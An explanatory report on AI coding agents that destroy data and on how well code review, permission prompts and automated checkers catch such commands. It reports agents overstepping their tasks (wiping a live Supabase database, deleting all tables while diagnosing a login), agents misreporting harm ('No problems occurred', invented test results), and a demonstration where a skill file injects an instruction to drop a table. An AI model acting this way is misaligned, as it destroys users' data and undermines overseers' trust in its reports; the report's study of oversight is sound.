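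The second case looks more like a reading task. In late July 2026, a developer was reworking pages on a personal website with Claude Opus 5. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the site's live Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The task therefore allowed changes, but the command that destroyed the data was `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure.

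Prisma, a tool that helps programs work with databases, records changes to a database's structure in files called migrations. To work out what structure those files should produce, Prisma replays them in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but hosted providers often don't allow that. The user then has to supply an address, and the agent supplied the address of the live database.

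Prisma wiped the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), this was possible because the developer had given the agent production access. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

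Madden, who leads the Prisma team that makes the tool, blames such losses more on tools than on agents. In another case Madden mentions, a request about one field led to the deletion of 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the production database. Madden adds that error messages often include instructions for overriding a safeguard, such as "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings." An agent trying to make a command succeed may simply follow them. Madden is also promoting a new version of Prisma without a shadow database, but mostly criticizes Prisma's own earlier versions, which makes the criticism more credible.

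An AI asked to diagnose a problem can start trying to fix it without the user noticing. *Critical Bug Report*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes one such case. The user was using Google's Antigravity tool to find out why an administrator couldn't get into an app. The user stopped a command that had failed to connect, then found the whole database empty. The AI said it had tried to reset the administrator's password and had accidentally deleted all the tables. Its connection evidently had permission to do both. The user had only a few clients and was restoring their information by hand.

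### What 290 public reports contain

Individual stories are weak evidence of which failures are common. The broadest collection of reports is by Zhong and colleagues, who presented it in 2026 at SOSP, an operating systems conference. It contains 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issue pages, where users report software problems. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

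The researchers classified 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described weaknesses without demonstrated harm. To label the causes and consequences, they read 100 reports and wrote definitions. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

The causes fall into three groups, which overlap because one report can have several:

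| Cause | Reports out of 290 | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), instructions from an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), rules too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval of a prompt that didn't convey the effect (31) |

The 130 wrong actions include most of the mistakes described above. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. One agent had permission to delete the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In 27 reports the model used a tool incorrectly, as with the tilde.

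The harness has the highest count, but the table includes the 83 weaknesses, and people who report a weakness are often describing a gap in a harness's safeguards that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The count therefore doesn't show that harnesses cause most losses. If a model deletes the wrong folder and the harness doesn't stop it, the report counts under both, so being counted as a cause isn't quite the same as being at fault.

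The researchers based their figures on consequences on the 207 incidents and exploits combined, not just the confirmed incidents, and left out reports in which the relevant fact was unknown. Overwriting or otherwise damaging files accounted for 44% of cases, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases.

Users could not fully recover in 40% of cases (23% total loss, 17% partial loss). Another 29% took substantial effort to undo, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to undo. Some of the permanent cases involved leaked credentials, which nobody can make secret again.

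In 68% of cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent said "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In another 11%, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Users therefore can't rely on an agent's answer when they ask whether a task changed anything. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but users who never notice seldom write reports, so the true share of unnoticed cases is probably higher than in these reports.

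These numbers don't give the probability that an agent will delete something, because nobody publishes reports about the sessions that end without harm. Serious losses also attract more attention than small ones. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but this could reflect how many people use each product, what they use it for or where they complain. The collection is good evidence that these failures happen in many products and for several reasons, but it doesn't show which products are safer.

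### Three meanings of "read-only"

People use the term "read-only" for a wish, a label or a permission, and only a permission prevents a write.

A read-only instruction is part of the request, such as "and don't change anything". Of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, 38 include a case in which the model ignored one. In 28, some of them possibly the same reports, the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text when the harness shortened a long session. A model that followed instructions more reliably would fix only the first problem, because no model can follow an instruction it no longer has. An instruction also can't prevent a mistake about what a command does. The agent that ran `prisma migrate diff` could have been trying to follow a read-only instruction, since comparing two database structures sounds like reading.

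A read-only label is a name, mode or description that leads people to expect no changes. Examples include `EXPLAIN`, `SELECT`, `diff` and a comment at the top of a script. A flag that marks a script as read-only, such as the one Red Hat uses, is also just a label unless the system enforces it. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as limiting agents to read-only operations until the user approves a plan. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged in December 2025 a "critical bug" in how the mode enforced its limits, after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs. Neither Plan Mode nor the user's typed instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", had prevented this.

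The system that carries out writes also enforces read-only permissions. With a read-only role, the database rejects a `DELETE` whether it comes from a mistaken script, an `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` or a tool that routinely wipes tables. In the junction case, a clean-up process that could only read the live files would have failed when it tried to delete the first one.

A script can turn off some of the read-only settings meant to restrict it. PostgreSQL lets a connection start in read-only mode, which blocks ordinary changes to tables. This protects against accidents better than a comment does, but if the script's role has permission to write, the script can turn the mode off with one more command and make changes. Marking a file read-only on Linux has a similar weakness, because the file's owner can remove the mark, and deleting the file depends on the folder's permissions anyway.

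Even an enforced read-only permission limits only the access it applies to. A role that can read a table but can also call a stored function with its owner's rights may still be able to delete rows through that function. A read-only database role wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion either, because the agent used a different credential to delete the storage underneath the database. A task is read-only only if every credential the script can reach is read-only. Madden writes of Prisma's new safeguards that no tool can physically stop a process that holds the production keys from opening its own connection.

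## What did review before execution rely on, and what changes when an agent writes the script?

Somebody can read a script before starting it, even when the process will hold the production keys. Organisations built several checks on that idea long before agents existed, and most are still in use.

### Four traditional checks

In peer code review, a programmer proposes a change and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. The proposal is usually a pull request, a page that shows the added and removed lines (the diff) and collects comments. Approval shows that a second person saw the text and didn't object, but it is less certain that they understood it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they reviewed.

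Approval of a change to a running system establishes that someone accountable considered what the change would do to that particular system. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* lists rules that the US government applies to cloud services its agencies use. Before making a change, an organisation must analyse how it could affect security and privacy, and must consider that analysis when approving or rejecting the change. In the strictest class, software must block the change until it is approved, and the analysis must take place in a separate test environment.

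To sign a script, the signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file, and anyone can later check that value. PowerShell, Microsoft's shell for Windows, has a policy called AllSigned that blocks unsigned scripts, as Microsoft's *about_Signing* explains. A valid signature shows who signed the script and that nobody has altered it since, but the script could still delete the wrong folder.

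Tools that use lists of approved programs "permit known good activity and block all other", according to *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), whereas antivirus software blocks what is known to be bad. A list can identify a program by its location, name, publisher or hash, which is a short value that changes whenever the file's contents change. An entry on the list means somebody has already decided to allow that program.

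Together, these checks assume that a fixed text exists before the run, that the reviewer sees all the code that will run, knows the system it will run on and has time to read it, and that the approved text is what runs. None of these assumptions ever held everywhere. An administrator typing commands at a terminal chooses each one after seeing the result of the last, and no colleague reads them first. But the administrator writes each command and so knows what it contains. When an agent writes the commands, there may be no person who knows what they contain.

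### A text that doesn't exist yet

Suppose the shop's customer table had no `last_login` column. The agent's first script would fail, and the database's error message would go back to the model. The agent might then list the table's columns, find nothing about logins, search the other tables and find one called `sessions`. Its next script would combine the two tables. Nobody could have read that script when the employee typed the request, because the agent didn't yet know which table and column names to use.

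Agents normally make most of their model calls in response to tool results rather than user messages. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and Codex. On average, each request involved 0.9 model calls triggered by a user message and 7.8 triggered by tool results.

A reviewer can't realistically read every possible script in advance either. If three commands could plausibly follow each result, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences after ten results.

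It is worth reading an agent's plan beforehand because it can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task. When Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, the most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. But a plan describes commands that the agent has not yet written. "Compare the two database structures" would have been a sensible line in a plan for the task that wiped the Supabase database, because the mistake was in the address the agent supplied later.

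The other reply is that the harness can pause before each run, when the next command has a fixed text even though later ones don't. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a boundary between two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At the higher level, the person approves only the finished outcome, such as a pull request or a working app. The same agent can operate at either level, so whether the reviewer has a fixed text depends partly on how people choose to use the agent. A pause restores the first assumption for one command at a time, and its value depends on the other four assumptions.

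### Code without a file

An agent doesn't have to save a script before running it. It can put the whole program in the command:

```sh
python3 -c 'import os, psycopg
db = psycopg.connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
print(db.execute("SELECT count(*) FROM customers").fetchone())'
```

The shell passes everything between the single quotation marks to Python as an argument. Python runs it without saving it to a file. Once the process ends, the only copy may be in the harness's log.

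Inline code can be easier for a person to review at a permission prompt, because the prompt can show the whole program instead of just a file name. But checks that attach to files don't cover inline code. PowerShell checks signatures on script files and a few related types. Microsoft warns that the policy behind these checks "isn't a security system that restricts user actions", because a user can type the contents of a forbidden script at the command line. An agent can do the same without intending to evade the policy, because a short program is easier to run that way.

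Linux now offers a stricter option, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*. An interpreter can check with the kernel whether it may run a script file. When a separate setting is on, interpreters should also refuse program text passed as an argument. Both restrictions are off by default and work only if the interpreter is written to enforce them. The documentation recommends the second setting for services that nobody uses interactively, because arbitrary commands "would be much more difficult to check". On the employee's laptop, that setting would block the agent's inline programs, whether harmful or not.

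A script the agent does save creates a different problem for signatures and lists because it is new. According to Sedgewick and colleagues, a hash is useful only if someone already knows it belongs to a good file. They warn that even a routine update can make a familiar program unknown, so that the tool blocks it. An agent may produce dozens of unknown files in an afternoon.

An administrator could allow agent-written scripts in several ways, but each gives up most of the check. Approving the Python interpreter lets it run any script. Approving a folder allows whatever the agent puts there, which is why Sedgewick and colleagues call a file's location a very weak attribute unless strict controls limit who can write to it. Many tools also let an administrator name a trusted updater, a program whose new files are approved automatically. If the harness were a trusted updater, every script it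 wrote would be approved before anyone had read it. Automatic signing has much the same result, because the signature would identify the agent that produced the script but wouldn't show whether the script was safe. PowerShell's looser RemoteSigned policy doesn't require a signature on scripts written on the same machine.

Approved lists suit machines that do the same work every day. Sedgewick and colleagues give the example of a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. Some of an agent's work is just as repetitive. If the shop wants its customer report every Monday, a colleague can read `inactive.py` once, record its hash and have the agent run that exact file each week. The packaging script that deleted a Cursor user's notes was also reusable, so there had been time to read it, but a reviewer would have had to notice its default output folder to see the danger.

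Even a saved script rarely contains all the code that will run. It may import libraries, call functions stored in a database or start other programs. With an agent, text that nobody thinks of as code can also lead to commands. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a controlled demonstration in which a developer asked Cursor to implement a fix from a ticket. The agent loaded a skill, a small file of instructions for handling tickets, that included an instruction to drop a table of insurance claims. The agent dropped the table using database access it already had.

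Migdal observes that code review before a merge can't catch an instruction that an agent loads while it is running. The article first appeared on a security company's site, and Migdal recommends a kind of product that sits between an agent and a database, so there is reason to discount some of Migdal's pessimism about existing controls. A team could have read the skill file before installing it, and Migdal also recommends treating skills like any other outside software. But a reviewer who read only the website's code would have had no reason to open the skill file.

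### A system the reviewer may not know

A command's safety often depends on facts outside its text, as the PocketOS and Supabase losses showed. Change approval deals with this by tying the review to a known system. FedRAMP requires organisations to keep a current description of how a system is set up and an inventory of its parts. Peer reviewers often have similar knowledge because they maintain the same code.

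People often use agents because they lack that knowledge. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents in everyday use, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code or behaviour (18.2% of prompts). About 54% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they used agents to explore unfamiliar code or technologies. Jha and colleagues add that people with little or no programming experience now build and publish whole applications by conversation. For them, an approval prompt that displays the full script may be no more informative than one that shows only its name.

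The agent may well know more about the system's current state than its user does. It might have read a settings file two minutes ago that the user last opened in March. It also changes the system as it works, by installing packages, moving files and switching folders, so a reviewer judging the fortieth command needs to know what the first 39 did. The agent's summary can help, but then the reviewer is relying on the same model that wrote the command. In the Supabase case, a reviewer who accepted the agent's view of which database was disposable would have approved the command.

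### How long the reading would take

Suppose an agent issues 300 commands in a session. Of these, 240 are single lines that take ten seconds each to read. The other 60 run 30-line scripts, and the reader spends five seconds on each line. These assumptions are fairly generous for a reader trying to work out what a script would do.

| | Number | Reading time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-line commands | 240 | 10 seconds | 40 minutes |
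| Scripts of 30 lines | 60 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| All commands | 300 | 38 seconds on average | 3 hours 10 minutes |

The agent needs less time than the reader. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median step took 4.9 seconds to generate and 0.1 seconds to execute. At that pace, 300 steps with one command each would take 25 minutes. The averages are much higher, at 11.5 seconds to generate and 16.8 seconds to execute, because a few steps run for minutes or hours. At those averages, the same 300 steps would take about 2 hours 20 minutes. The reader would need between 1.3 and 7.6 times as long as the agent, reading the whole time.

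Most sessions are much shorter. The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and the busiest 1% had at least 1,438. Shell commands make up more than 45% of the tool calls in *SWE-chat* and 37.4% in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by agents working on GitHub. A median session might therefore include about a dozen commands. Someone could feasibly read these in under eight minutes, although the median session lasted only about five minutes.

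Long sessions matter disproportionately because they contain a large share of all commands. Users also have little reason to keep watching them. In the Claude Code sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) analyses, users wrote an average of 5.8 messages while the agent made 52.4 tool calls.

A harness can save time by not pausing for every command. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes one that runs commands such as `ls`, `cat` and `git diff` without asking, and refuses `rm -rf`, `sudo` and several others by default. If a list of commands allowed without asking covered all 240 single-line commands in the example, the reader would save 40 minutes. The scripts would still take two and a half hours to read, and a list of command names is little help in judging what they contain.

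Timing data also suggest that people often don't read commands before they run. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the time between a tool request and its result with the time the tool spent running. The difference, which includes any wait for approval, was 0.27 seconds or less for 90% of commands. That is too short for a person to read and approve a command, so at least these commands must have started without a person reading them at that point. Some may have been routine, or confined to a sandbox. The data come from a small group of developers' research work, so other users may behave differently. Still, the logs are direct evidence, and they agree with self-reports in the survey by Wu and colleagues, where 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents.

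### When the approved text changes

A hash or signature ties approval to exact contents, so changing a single character voids it. The check still has to apply to the same file that runs. Linux kernel documentation recommends that interpreters check a file they have already opened instead of checking its path. This prevents someone from swapping in a different file after the check, the kind of swap that makes set-user-ID scripts dangerous.

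Permission prompts often tie approval only to the wording of a command. Suppose an employee approves `npm test` and chooses not to see the prompt again. `npm` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file specifies for "test". An agent with permission to edit project files can change that entry, or the tests themselves. It might have a good reason, such as adding a step that empties the test database before each run. But if the database setting points to the live shop, the next `npm test` empties the customer table, and the employee sees no prompt because the wording of the command hasn't changed.

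The same can happen with `python3 inactive.py`, because agents routinely revise a script after an error and run it again under the same name. A harness could record the file's hash with each approval and request approval again when the hash changes. This would detect changes to the main script, but not to the libraries and settings it uses unless the harness hashed those too. It would also add prompts to sessions that already have more commands than people read.

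### Delivered code and the actions behind it

Most research on how people review AI's work examines pull requests, which contain the code an agent delivers but not the commands it ran while producing that code. Wu and colleagues treat code review and action approval as separate checks, because an action can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

Suppose the employee asks for a new page on the shop's website that lists inactive customers. To test the page, the agent adds a few invented customers to the database. It then removes them with an inline script, but a condition in the script is too loose, so it also deletes 300 real customers. The pull request contains only the new page, so a colleague could read every line, find no faults and be right to approve it.

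Git wouldn't reveal the loss, because the customer table isn't in the code repository. The harness in the study of harness design doesn't record which files a shell command changed, but prompts the model to run `git status` or `git diff` afterwards. Those commands compare files inside the project, so they also can't show that a folder elsewhere on the laptop is missing.

The most encouraging evidence about reduced review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests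 as AI-authored.

The share of the company's pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work declined slightly, though one might have expected it to rise if human review had been catching many serious faults.

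That counts against the view that less human review must lead to worse software. He and his colleagues treat it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and note that counting reverts misses many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They also studied only one company, with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

Their result provides almost no evidence about commands, however, because a pull request contains the changes that a developer proposes to keep. If an agent had deleted a database while preparing a pull request, the deletion would not have been among the 196,212 items, and reverting an item would not have undone it. Delivered code also goes through automated tests and reviews, where someone can stop it before the merge, and reverting remains possible for months afterwards. A command has none of these safeguards unless the harness, the user or the system it affects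 provides them.

Two studies of open-source projects have the same limit, although their findings are less reassuring. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people produced with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. It proposes that independent auditors ask the people responsible for selected pieces of work to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody understood a piece well enough, development that depended on it would stop. The audit would cover the process as well as the code, so it might reveal careless commands, but only after they had run.

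The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little evidence that people who are careful with code are also careful with commands. About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as using the internet or running destructive commands. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be reasonable. Developers who inspected diffs, however, less often approved four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

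Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session by default, including the commands, so many of the other developers probably have a record they never read.

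## How well do people judge commands when asked to approve them?

A log shows what a command did only after it has run. A permission prompt lets the user refuse the command beforehand, but this helps only if the user notices that something is wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often people notice.

### One dangerous command in each session

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no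 harm.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The permission checker from Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed (about 5%), and both allowed the other 110. A person reviewing the checker's approvals would have added very little, at least at the level of attention these testers had.

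Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The checker's refusal rate stayed flat.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone paid to finish a coding task in a test environment might approve a deletion that they would refuse on a work laptop connected to the shop's customer table. But people are often more careful when they know they are being evaluated, so it is hard to say how the setting affected the result. The setting is a weaker explanation for the decline, because it stayed the same throughout each session, though testers may have learned along the way that nothing bad happened. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may simply have been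 the quickest to click.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results in the announcement that made the checker the default. The announcement includes no examples of the commands and reports only how many dangerous ones the testers and the checker stopped. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that testers refused. Still, people working on their own projects would have to score more than six times as high as the testers did to match the checker.

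In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to approve every few steps won't do it safely, but points out that the checker would still have let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment doesn't contradict that advice, because it measured what typical testers did, not what a careful person could do. But the decline over a session suggests that staying careful is difficult.

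### Approvals in ordinary use

In Anthropic's records of Claude Code use on real projects, users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the earlier post, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover anything the Python interpreter runs, including `inactive.py`.

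Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but careful review could also produce a high approval rate. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands and a careful user would refuse ten of them. Someone who reads every command and makes no mistakes approves 99%, while someone who never looks approves 100%, a difference of only one percentage point.

The comparison with plans is more suggestive, but rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different approach, even when nothing in the plan is dangerous. Plans are also usually written in ordinary language, so users may reject more of them because they can understand them rather than because they are paying more attention.

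Late in long sessions, Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command about 5% of the time, while Claude Code users refuse 3% of all approval prompts. The comparison is rough because these are different people doing different work, but the small gap is what we would expect if people who had already answered many prompts could barely tell a dangerous command from a routine one.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved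 people's own work. However, users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval on because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

### Rules that users write for themselves

People who are tired of prompts could decide in advance which kinds of action to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through one scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had authorised, such as buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

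Yan compared three permission designs. In one, participants approved or refused every action. In another, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant. In the third, participants set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

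| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Time spent on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model allows or asks | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules cut the number of prompts but blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions. After statistical adjustment, the blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than with approval of each action. It was also 14.5 points lower than with the model, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead under all three designs. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but found a similar result among the 94 people who were randomly assigned at the start.

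The rules blocked so few actions mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The 35 people in this group faced 245 out-of-scope actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the remaining 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran.

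Why people approved so many is less clear. Those who wrote their own rules approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions in their prompts, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Some difference is expected, because the strictest participants had already used "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But even with every "never" counted as a refusal, 60% of out-of-scope actions went ahead in the group with rules. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, but Yan didn't ask them why they approved actions. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs.

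A firm rule could have done much better for actions involving private information. Both such actions were out of scope, so "never" would have blocked them without holding up the task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose it, but participants couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that both actions would be out of scope, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice. Yan suggests that an interface could show people examples of the actions that "ask" would send to them for approval, and could propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

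In the group with the model, the model sent all seven out-of-scope actions to every participant for a decision, and participants approved 142 of 308, or 46%. Software can pick out the right actions to review, and people may still approve many of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, the checker normally blocks such an action itself and leaves the agent to look for another approach.

Some approvals in Yan's experiment were not mistakes, because Yan counted an action as out of scope if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant liked the idea. Among people who decided on each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might appreciate, while 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The experiment involved no real money or messages. Some approvals did contradict participants' earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants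 had answered questions about similar actions, sometimes with "never". Under their "ask" rules, they were later asked about 56 of the actions they had ruled out in this way, and they approved 24.

### What developers report about themselves

One might expect programmers to judge commands better than Yan's participants did. Two recent studies asked people who work in software how they handle approvals, so the results describe what those people believe or are willing to admit about their own habits.

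In the survey by Wu and colleagues, even careful code reviewers often approved some actions without close review. The share of all developers who did so ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did. These developers may pay less attention to the prompts because they watch the agent's output and interrupt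 it when necessary.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after a series of similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

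Around 77% of them said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention if the prompt shows which requests are risky. It would do little for the shop's employee, because `python3 inactive.py` doesn't look like a request to write or delete anything, and after the third revision of the script it isn't unexpected either.

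The 48% who said they read carefully and the 13.6% who refused Anthropic's dangerous command are hard to compare, because different people answered different questions, and someone can read a command carefully and still misjudge it. A fairer comparison needs both measures from the same people. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected both in *Looks Fine to Me*, but for code rather than commands. They had 36 programmers use an agent to write six small Python functions each. Two of the six contained a fault that the study's automatic checks didn't catch, and the programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functionality.

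The programmers missed 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code four or five out of five. Self-rated beginners caught 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with agents made no detectable difference. The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence. When they rated their checking higher than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and were more likely to have found the fault, so a developer who admits to skimming is probably right.

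### Tired reviewers and uninformative prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people to stop paying close attention after many similar prompts. A prompt may also fail to show what the command will do, which is a separate problem but easily confused with fatigue. Zhong and colleagues found both problems in their collection of public reports. A rested reviewer can still misjudge an uninformative prompt, and more informative prompts may not help if reviewers are too tired to read them.

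Fatigue probably explains much of the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. It explains less well why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early in a session, although some may have already developed a habit of approving commands in earlier work.

The remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent is working. The most common way to reduce prompts is to let users choose "always allow", but each choice adds to what the agent can do without asking. Salerno and her colleagues warn that a series of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a harness shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. A harness can also let commands run without a prompt inside a sandbox and ask only when one needs to reach outside it. According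 to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that this reduced prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

An organisation can also measure whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, much as Anthropic did with its replaced prompt. An occasional obvious failure might also restore some attention, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

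Showing fewer approval prompts doesn't help a reviewer who sees only the command `python3 inactive.py`. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts show the raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a list of changed lines or a plan summary, usually accompany file edits and plans rather than commands.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to have better information. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, which nobody could learn from the request.

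The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
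| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference was so small that there may be no real effect. It didn't help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved seven of 30 with either version. The requests concerned email, documents and purchases, so the results may not carry over to shell commands. Half of the requests were unsafe, whereas in ordinary work nearly all are harmless and people have less reason to be suspicious.

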